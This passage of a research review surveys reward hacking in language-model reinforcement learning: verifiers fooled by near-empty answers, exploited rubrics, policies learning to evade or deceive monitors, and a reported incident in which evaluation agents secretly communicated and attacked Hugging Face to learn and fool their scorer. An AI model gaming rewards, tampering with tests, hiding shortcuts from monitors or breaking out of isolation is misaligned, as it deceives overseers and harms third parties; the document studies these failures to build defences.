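OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% on average, with a highest rate of 37.3%, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4% on average, with a highest rate of 57.7%. The result for general-verifier may help explain why that verifier damaged a policy in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment.

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge agreed with people more often than the 7-billion one, but it accepted five times as many near-empty answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest of these answers in the Qwen2.5 family, but its verdicts on ordinary answers were nearly random. The acceptance rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

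A large judge may solve the problem itself and then compare its own solution, instead of the policy's, with the reference. This would explain why hiding the question lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one benchmark but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another. Judges often need to see general reasoning questions to grade the answers.

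Extra inference compute did not reliably stop judges from accepting near-empty answers. When the judges reasoned before the verdict and took a majority of five votes, the acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger judge had accepted most near-empty answers when it answered without reasoning, so answering directly cannot explain xVerify's resistance, and its training is a more likely reason.

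Zhao and colleagues found a simple remedy. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded examples, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions, and added only the first sentence of each to the set, labelled as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on all 180,000 examples accepted almost none of the ten test answers, which were not in its training data, and remained as accurate on ordinary answers. But most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, which alone had reduced the acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The tests also used a fixed list of attacks, and a policy in training can find others.

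### Errors in applying a rubric

A rubric might seem harder to exploit than a single verdict because it breaks quality down into specific criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at the data company Scale AI by training Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric. A verifier marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met.

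They compared a weak training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel that graded the answers but supplied no rewards. Every 25 steps, the researchers found the criteria that the training verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated

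exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the verifier credits 100 new criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 40 of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it counts a credit only when every panel model rejects it.

| Subject | Training verifier | Wrongly credited before training (% of all criteria) | Exploitation rate during training |
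|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 5.5 | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong verifier, the two rewards stayed close. The researchers repeated the medical experiment with the weak verifier and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. This matches Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy did not exploit a fixed reward model sooner.

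The exploitation rate includes ordinary verifier errors as well as learned exploits. As real improvements become rarer, these errors make up a larger share of the new credits, even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the verifier. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, give separate evidence of harm. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

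The researchers used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer implied but did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed during training, so the policies seem to have exploited common weaknesses more often without discovering new types of weakness.

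Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of trouble in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions, and measured how probable the policy found those same answers with and without the rubric:

self-internalization gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it)

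If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.2. A gap closer to zero means the policy's normal answers have become more like those it gives when it can see the rubric. With the weak verifier, the gap moved towards zero until the middle of training, then stalled or reversed. In all four main runs, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide roughly when to stop training, without consulting a stronger grader.

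### Failures that the rubric leaves out

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. The panel compared answers from the starting policy with answers from the policy trained on medical questions with the strong verifier. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

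On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science when the policy was trained with the weak verifier, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science, though, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without rubrics.

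The rubrics encouraged the policy to write more. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Training raised the share of the first group that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

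This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers did not retrain a policy with more weight on the second group. They ran each configuration only once, and the models in their reference panel may share biases, including about length. HealthBench cannot settle the matter because it also uses rubrics, with 76.1% of their weight on criteria that reward content. The self-internalization gap does not solve the problem either, because with the strong verifier it kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the starting policy when judging without rubrics.

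### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A policy cannot learn to exploit a flaw until it writes an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict exploits before training. They call their measure exposure:

exposure = (share of the policy's answers that fit a pattern) × (share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern)

Suppose a training step uses 256 answers. If 2% of them contain a pattern that the judge approves 60% of the time, that pattern earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and is approved 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, although the judge approves it less often.

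Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, almost never wrote the known types of worthless answer on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 samples fit any of 14 patterns, most of which came from Huang and colleagues' attacks. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on small amounts of each pattern, choosing the amounts independently of how often the judges accepted that pattern. They then trained it with GRPO in 36 main runs, using seven judges.

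The policy exploited a judge in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2. Six more runs used pairs of patterns that exposure ranked differently from either acceptance rate or starting frequency. In all six, exposure predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first and roughly when. Exposure also predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs where a rule blocked one pattern.

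The same method reproduced Huang and colleagues' surprising result. The policy exploited their fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from in only one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted some of the patterns far more often than the original model did, which raised their exposure.

Exploitation depended on problem difficulty. The policy exploited judges in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems after the special fine-tuning, but in none of 12 on easier ones. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of all answers, so an accepted exploit received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easier problems, they accepted nearly two-thirds, so the advantage was only 0.7 or 0.8. A pattern also has to be accepted more often than the average answer to become more common, and good answers raise that average on easier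 problems.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. As one pattern takes over, another that the judge accepts more often can displace it if the policy still occasionally writes the second pattern. Blocking the first exploit may therefore achieve little. In two runs where the researchers blocked the pattern that had previously taken over, another emerged in its place only 10 to 20 steps later than the original had.

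The newer judges in the study varied widely. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one pattern on 85% of problems and the others rarely or never, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems. A judge can therefore resist all the known attacks, but the method covers only patterns that someone has already listed and has not been tested on larger policies. Without the special fine-tuning, the small policy exploited none of its judges within 300 steps.

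### Agents that investigated their scorer

The exploits in these experiments could start with an answer that the policy wrote by chance. A more capable model can also reason about how its grader works and search for a weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an extreme case at OpenAI, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research.

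In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

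According to METR, the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. After reading the benchmark's paper, they expected the scorer to also check their transcripts for evidence of whether they had used the intended weakness. They looked for ways to fake or hide that evidence, and hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would reveal more about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not include this check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

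This account of the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning and messages. The investigators had six days to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents. They warn that the AI agents doing this analysis made mistakes.

The incident took place during an evaluation, so it does not show a policy learning an exploit from training rewards. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly explains this by describing a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Agents in that run increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package used a flaw in the testing interface to copy the original,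 and received a high reward.

OpenAI says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. It reports a trend within one run and does not compare the model with one that never received such rewards. OpenAI also thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together. Task difficulty could have contributed too, since 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Lyu and colleagues also saw exploits only on hard problems, but their explanation depends on how GRPO distributes rewards during training, so it cannot by itself explain what agents did in an evaluation.

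## Can the grader be trained alongside the policy?

As the policy changes, a fixed grader can misjudge new kinds of answer, or it can give almost every answer the same high score, which leaves GRPO with few differences in score to learn from. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one type of checklist to grade a policy's answers before training and after 120 steps. The average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95, and the share of groups in which every answer got the same score rose from 19% to 53%. With scores on a continuous scale, the share of tied groups fell from 50% to 34%, so the problem depends partly on how the grader scores.

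Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied an image generator whose rewards came from a frozen copy of its own image-understanding component. As training changed the generator, the correlation between this judge's scores and those of an outside panel of three models fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

Developers can update a grader in three ways. They can retrain it on the policy's latest answers, or train a single model both to solve problems and to grade solutions. They can also train two models against each other, so that the policy learns to get high scores from the grader while the grader learns to find faults in the policy's new answers.

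Retraining the reward model usually requires people to label the new answers, which is slow and complicates training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) tried to avoid this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO, sampled ten answers to each instruction and grouped those with the same meaning. If one group was large enough, they labelled an answer from it as better than an answer from outside it. They then retrained the reward model on these pairs and the original human-labelled pairs, and used the retrained model to train a new policy.

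In human comparisons, the new policy beat a reference model 57.4% of the time, up from 55.1% for ordinary PPO. The gain is small for a method that trains both models twice. The labels also rest on the assumption that the policy's most common answer is the best one, so they can't correct a mistake that the policy makes most of the time.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) combined all three ways of renewing a grader to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. Many proof problems have no final answer to check.

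The researchers first trained a verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write a critique and then give a score. For a correctly formatted critique, its reward was

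1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward ignores the content of the critique. A verifier could score a bad proof 0 because of an error it had invented and still earn the full reward. The researchers therefore had experts score critiques too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The critiques' average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. But the meta-verifier produced these ratings, so part of the rise could come from critiques that exploit its weaknesses.

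Next, the researchers trained the prover, with the verifier's scores as rewards. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward to

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-critique

The verifier supplies the proof score. The accuracy term is 1 minus the difference between that score and the prover's own score. The table shows the reward when the self-critique gets the top quality rating.

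| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover earns more by admitting a flaw than by hiding it, and more still by fixing it before it submits the proof.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. At first, human annotators labelled these with the help of several AI critiques of each proof. The researchers then automated the process. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each reported error several times. A majority of these checks must confirm the error. The proof's label is the lowest score among the analyses with confirmed errors, provided enough of them give that score. If the checks confirm no errors, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining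 proofs or send them to human experts.

Extra compute helps because repeated attempts can find an error that a single attempt usually misses. But, as with voting, repeated analyses by one model share many of the same mistakes. If the verifier never detects a certain type of error, every analysis passes a proof containing it, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that type of error.

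Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report that, in quality checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgement. Apart from these checks, human judgement entered those rounds only through the proofs and critiques that experts had scored earlier.

The final model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of six problems, and on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, solving four of six with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human participant scored 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded those proofs. That comparison is weaker evidence because only DeepSeek's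 model had trained to satisfy that verifier.

The competition results also relied on a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The results show that the whole system can produce excellent proofs, but not how much updating the verifier contributed.

### Renewed graders against frozen ones

A fair test would give the updated and frozen graders the same total compute. The closest experiments from 2026 train the policy similarly in both cases but don't give the frozen grader extra compute to match what the updates use.

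*EvoRS* changed the grading system during training but kept the grading model's parameters fixed. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model graded a 4-billion-parameter policy's writing and roleplay. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 read recent answers and their grades, looked for a weakness in the grading system and proposed several changes, which could alter the criteria, how the grader scored them or how it combined the scores. The program tested each proposal on the same answers and adopted the best one only if it fixed the problem without worsening grades that were already sound.

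The table shows the policy's scores on two benchmarks, averaged over three AI judges. All the training runs used the same data, number of sampled answers and grading model.

| Grading system | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Simple rubric, fixed | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Final evolved system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Evolving criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 |
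| Evolving whole system | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The third row is the most informative because it uses the full method's final grading system from the first step. The policy still did far worse at roleplay than with the evolving system. So the benefit came partly from changing the system during training, and different stages seem to have needed different systems. However, the advantage in writing was only 0.7 points, and the frozen systems had no equivalent of the compute that GPT-5.4 used. GPT-5.4 also supplied outside judgement, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model could manage its own grading.

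Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, updated the reward model's parameters instead. In their agent tasks, the outcome O is +1 if the whole attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails. The reward model assesses each step three times, giving +1 or −1 each time. The rewards for the policy and the reward model are

reward for a step = O + average of its three assessments

reward for an assessment = reward for the step × that assessment

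Suppose two assessments of a step are positive and one is negative, for an average of 1/3. The step's reward is this average plus the outcome O, which is 1 for success and −1 for failure. If the attempt succeeds, the step's reward is 4/3, so the positive assessments receive 4/3 and the negative one −4/3. If it fails, the step's reward is −2/3, so the positive assessments receive −2/3 and the negative one 2/3. The average can never outweigh O, so the outcome always decides which assessments training favours. The policy and the reward model therefore can't converge on a false standard together, but training also penalises the reward model for approving a good step in a failed attempt.

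Compared with a fixed reward model, joint training raised success from 51.1% to 55.6% in a text-based game (about six more of 140 tasks) and from 48.3% to 49.6% in computer use (about three more of 230). For programming, the reward model wrote unit tests. On the LiveBench benchmark, joint training raised the accuracy of these tests from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the policy's accuracy rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%. The true outcomes probably already gave the policy most of the training signal it needed.

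Updating the grader during training also helped in other experiments. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that freezing the verifier lowered the policy's results on all five benchmarks and that the frozen verifier's error rate rose during training. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that updated reward models had an advantage in robotics, with matched data and policy-training budgets.

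A stronger frozen grader may provide some of the benefit of training the grader alongside the policy. In *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), one vision-language model serves as the verifier and fills other roles. Freezing this internal verifier lowered scores by 1.73 and 1.22 points on two sets of tests. Replacing it with a stronger external verifier, also frozen, recovered more than half of the loss.

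### When a model grades its own answers

A policy that grades itself needs no second model, and its grader is never outdated in the ordinary sense. The main objection is that the policy may approve its own mistakes and learn to repeat them. This risk depends on whether its verdicts determine its rewards.

Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, kept the two apart. Their method, RL^V, rewards solutions that match known answers. It then reuses each solution as a lesson in grading, in which the same model learns to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the solution is correct. Training maximises

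reinforcement learning objective + λ × log-probability of the correct verdict

where λ sets the weight on grading. The model uses its own verdicts only after training, to choose among several solutions. With 512 solutions per problem on the MATH500 test, it was 4% more accurate than a model trained only to solve problems and then prompted to judge them. Learning to grade also improved accuracy on a single attempt in some runs. The method is cheap because training produces the graded solutions anyway, but it needs problems with known answers.

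In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords, using the model's own verdicts to determine its rewards. The model marked each item on a checklist as met or unmet, and its reward depended on the share it marked as met. Its score on the IFEval benchmark, which used fixed rules to measure its real progress, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

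The researchers give two reasons for the collapse. The model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of answer it writes most easily. It also uses the same parameters for writing and grading, so an update can raise the measured reward by making the grading more lenient.

They then added several protections. The model graded each checklist item several times. They trained its grading on examples with known labels, and on its own recent answers when the repeated verdicts agreed strongly enough. They also penalised it for approving items in answers that had failed the checklist overall. The table compares the results with those from other graders.

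| Grader | Training steps | IFEval score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 0 | 73.9 |
| The policy itself, no protections | 400 | 55.1 |
| Frozen copy of the starting policy | 200 | 73.8 |
| The policy itself, known labels and penalty, 3 votes | 100 | 75.6 |
| The same, with its recent answers added | 100 | 76.3 |
| The same, with 8 votes | 100 | 77.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, frozen | 200 | 82.4 |
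| Fixed rules | 200 | 87.2 |

The protected self-grader did better than the frozen copy, although it also had labelled examples and more votes. A stronger grader beat the self-grader by 5.4 points despite being frozen, though with twice as many training steps.

To separate two causes of failure, Chen and Pan trained their image generator with a frozen judge and with one that shared the generator's changing parameters. With the frozen judge, the generator could only exploit existing flaws, and its score on an independent benchmark fell by 7.6 points. With the shared judge, the score fell by 9.4 points. The shared judge also became worse at ranking a fixed set of good and bad images, which shows that training had damaged the judge itself. Periodic retraining on the judge's own labels didn't solve the problem. Each of five updates restored some agreement with the outside panel, but peak agreement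 fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

A vote among the policy's own answers is a simpler form of self-grading. The most common answer to a problem serves as the reference, and matching answers earn a reward. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which only 37% of these references were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because most wrong answers don't match a wrong reference, so they correctly earn nothing. But if all ten answers to a problem are wrong and the most common one appears twice, eight of the ten rewards are correct and training still reinforces a wrong answer. *Co-RL* (2026) found that long training with such votes ended in collapse.

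A small amount of outside evidence can prevent much of this damage. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a self-graded model's accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising. Giving the grader the true answer on 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. Chen and Pan froze their judge after 250 steps and had the outside panel score one image in 16, chosen mainly where the judge seemed to have drifted. This gave better results on two benchmarks than having an outside judge score every image. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a policy that learned to earn reward by praising its own output. Its proposed defence bases part of the reward on fixed rules, which praise can't influence.

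Which problems get an outside check also matters. In *Checking the Checkers*, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Methods with no outside signal only delayed collapse, and they couldn't correct an error that most of the policy's answers shared.

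## Which added checks keep a reward reliable?

Developers can also add checks around a grader instead of retraining it. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes how it does this when training agents to write software, and says a reward should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable reward takes little enough compute to use on every answer in training. A faithful reward reflects what the user wanted, not just a narrow part of it. A robust reward stays faithful on unfamiliar answers, even while training pushes the policy to exploit it.

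A grader should be inexpensive to run, hard to fool, and able to assess much of what a user wants, but most graders meet only two of these requirements. Tests are inexpensive and fairly hard to fool, but they cover a small part of what a user wants. An AI judge is also inexpensive and can consider more of what the user wants, but a policy can learn to exploit it. Human experts grade well and are hard to fool, but they can't grade every answer in a training run.

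The team gives two reasons why no fixed reward keeps working. Users can't state everything they want in advance, and often notice an omission only when an answer exposes it. A stronger policy also finds gaps in the reward that a weaker one never found. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it behaves as intended. The theorem rules out a perfect general checker, but it doesn't limit how accurate a checker can be on the programs a policy actually writes.

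### Removing bad tasks before training

The team builds coding tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects on GitHub. For each task, they restore the project to its state before the change, describe the problem to the agent, and run the tests that came with the real fix. An automatic check confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, but not that they match the description. Some descriptions refer to private chat discussions, and some tests pass only if the code repeats a spelling mistake from the original fix, so an agent that followed the description exactly could still fail.

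A judge therefore explores each project, runs commands, and decides whether the description is clear and whether the tests match it. Measured against human labels, a version that also saw the real fix had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 91 for clarity and 81 for the match. About one in four of its positive verdicts on the match was wrong. Even so, filtering tasks with this judge improved reinforcement learning results on two coding benchmarks and left results on a third benchmark about the same.

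Bad tasks were most common among those that the policy never solved. If no honest attempt can pass, training can reinforce only shortcuts.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested how problem difficulty affects cheating, using a 4-billion-parameter policy that could pass coding problems by overwriting the tests. On problems that the policy initially solved 20% of the time, it learned to cheat in every run. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, it learned to cheat in 60% of runs, and the cheating began about 70 steps later on average.

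### Judges that run what they grade

A web page can run without errors and still look bad or respond wrongly to a click. The Qwen team first graded pages with a static judge, which read the code and looked at screenshots, using a checklist of about 26 items per task. The judge's ranking of eight models correlated strongly with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91), but it agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain part of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning depends on individual grades, so errors that average out in a ranking of models can still distort training. Policies trained with static judges learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores.

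The team's newer judging system operates the page. A planner reads the page's structure and writes a full list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens. A judge then scores the code and frames from the recording against the checklist. Planning all the actions at once takes less compute than running an agent that decides each one in turn, and it avoids errors that build up over many steps.

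Reinforcement learning with this judge led to higher test scores than with the static ones, and the code stopped getting longer. Fine-tuning a model on pages the judge picked as the best of four raised its score on a human-graded test from 78 to 84, though that gain includes the effect of the extra fine-tuning itself.

No ready-made test suite covers every feature of a whole software project written from a description, so one team had an agent grade such projects by inspecting the code and writing its own tests. The agent often read the code without running it, and sometimes it repaired bugs before grading or argued that a failed test did not matter. With more detailed instructions, it picked the best of up to four projects on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%, but an even longer list of rules lowered that share to 59.6%.

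Users know best what they wanted, but they rarely give scores. One team used a language model to label 535,737 exchanges between engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 20% of the engineers' messages expressed disapproval and 3.5% expressed approval. The team used these labels directly in preference training rather than building a reward model from them, because it expected a policy to exploit a reward model. The resulting model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

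### Monitoring how a policy passes

Tests on finished code can't show how the agent produced it. An agent that copies the real fix from the web will pass, and training then reinforces searching for fixes. The Qwen team had already removed later changes from project histories and turned off network access where tasks did not need it. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes similar leaks in another team's training, where agents recovered fixes from a project's history or copied finished code from a build folder. That team also removed the leaks and protected its test files from changes.

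Even with these measures, Qwen's agents retrieved a solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Attempts in which agents tampered with the tests or the grading program passed less often than average, perhaps because agents tamper when they are stuck.

The team therefore added a monitor to training. It compares each attempt's commands, network requests and opened or edited files with a list of suspicious patterns, such as visiting the page of the original pull request. A match lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads recent attempts, prioritizing those that triggered the monitor or passed, and the team adds new shortcuts that recur to the list. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed without and with the monitor in training.

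| Benchmark | Passes by shortcut | Clean passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35 → 0.70 | 36.49 → 64.98 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76 → 0.84 | 50.73 → 66.33 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61 → 0.13 | 33.43 → 50.27 | 54.04 → 50.40 |
| Average | 28.57 → 0.56 | 40.22 → 60.53 | 68.79 → 61.09 |

The last column is the sum of the other two. On the tests alone, the monitor would appear to have made the policy 7.7 points worse.

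The team counts a pass as clean if it is not flagged by the same monitor that shaped the reward. Training therefore favours both honest attempts and shortcuts that the monitor misses, and both count as clean. The monitor may also flag harmless behaviour, such as when an agent looks up an earlier fix, learns nothing from it and repairs the bug itself. The unmonitored policy's clean score would then be too low, and a monitored policy could raise its own score just by avoiding such searches.

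Both kinds of error would exaggerate the gain in clean passes. Updating the list helps only with shortcuts that the reviewer recognises. A stronger test would compare the two policies in an environment where the shortcuts are impossible.

### When the policy learns what the monitor misses

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, set up a case where a policy switches to a shortcut that the monitor misses. The 8-billion-parameter policy had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target value, then return both its solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every use of the always-passing test but missed the other two cheats.

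When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged answers, the policy stopped writing tests that always pass. Instead, it deleted the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The monitor flagged none of the passing answers. The researchers deliberately chose monitors with blind spots that would make penalties fail, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in practice.

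Wong and colleagues used two more realistic monitors on their coding problems, a judge (Qwen3 235B) and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. In most runs, the policy still learned to overwrite the tests. Simulated monitors with random errors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. This fits the earlier evidence that systematic errors do more harm than random ones.

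The policy had learned to make its cheating look legitimate to the judge. Without a monitor, 5% of cheating answers had an explanation after the code and 5% printed labelled test cases. With the judge, those shares were 29% and 21%.

Even a monitor that a policy can't fool has to make cheating unprofitable. Code in this experiment earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing, and the standard penalty was 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a policy that solves 35% of problems honestly,

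expected reward for cheating = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

expected reward for an honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The last term covers honest attempts that the monitor wrongly flags. If the policy learns to evade the monitor, so that the monitor catches only 70% of cheating, cheating earns 1.4 and becomes the better choice. On problems that the policy solves only 10% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.5, so cheating still earns more even when the monitor catches 90% of cheating. This may be one reason easier problems reduced cheating.

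The harshest penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer. With it, the policy wrote only wrong answers in 40% of runs, because these let it keep the score low. Less extreme changes worked better in two other tasks. With a stronger judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier problems, the policy agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses no more often than one trained without that loophole. The same changes stopped a policy from filling biographies with invented facts.

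In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a monitor that reads the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter coding policy to penalize shortcuts during training. They trained the monitor on 133,009 attempts by the same model, each labeled for whether it tried a shortcut, even one that failed. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitor remained accurate as the policy changed.

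In Jiang and colleagues' test data, 98% of the shortcuts in tasks with editable tests involved changing those tests, so the monitor mostly had to catch one kind of cheating. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from earlier runs of the same task, and it was also highly effective. Monitors may therefore work best when developers already have many examples of the shortcuts the policy will try.

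### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor to control which parameters learn from an answer. They add two sets of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete after training. Flagged answers update only the set to be deleted, while other answers update both. Flagging doesn't change an answer's reward, so the model earns no extra reward by hiding a shortcut from the monitor.

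In the number task, the policy cheated on up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and almost never afterwards. Its solve rate on a version of the task without loopholes was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. During training, the policy kept to the kind of cheating that the monitor could detect, probably because it already earned full reward and had little to gain from other kinds.

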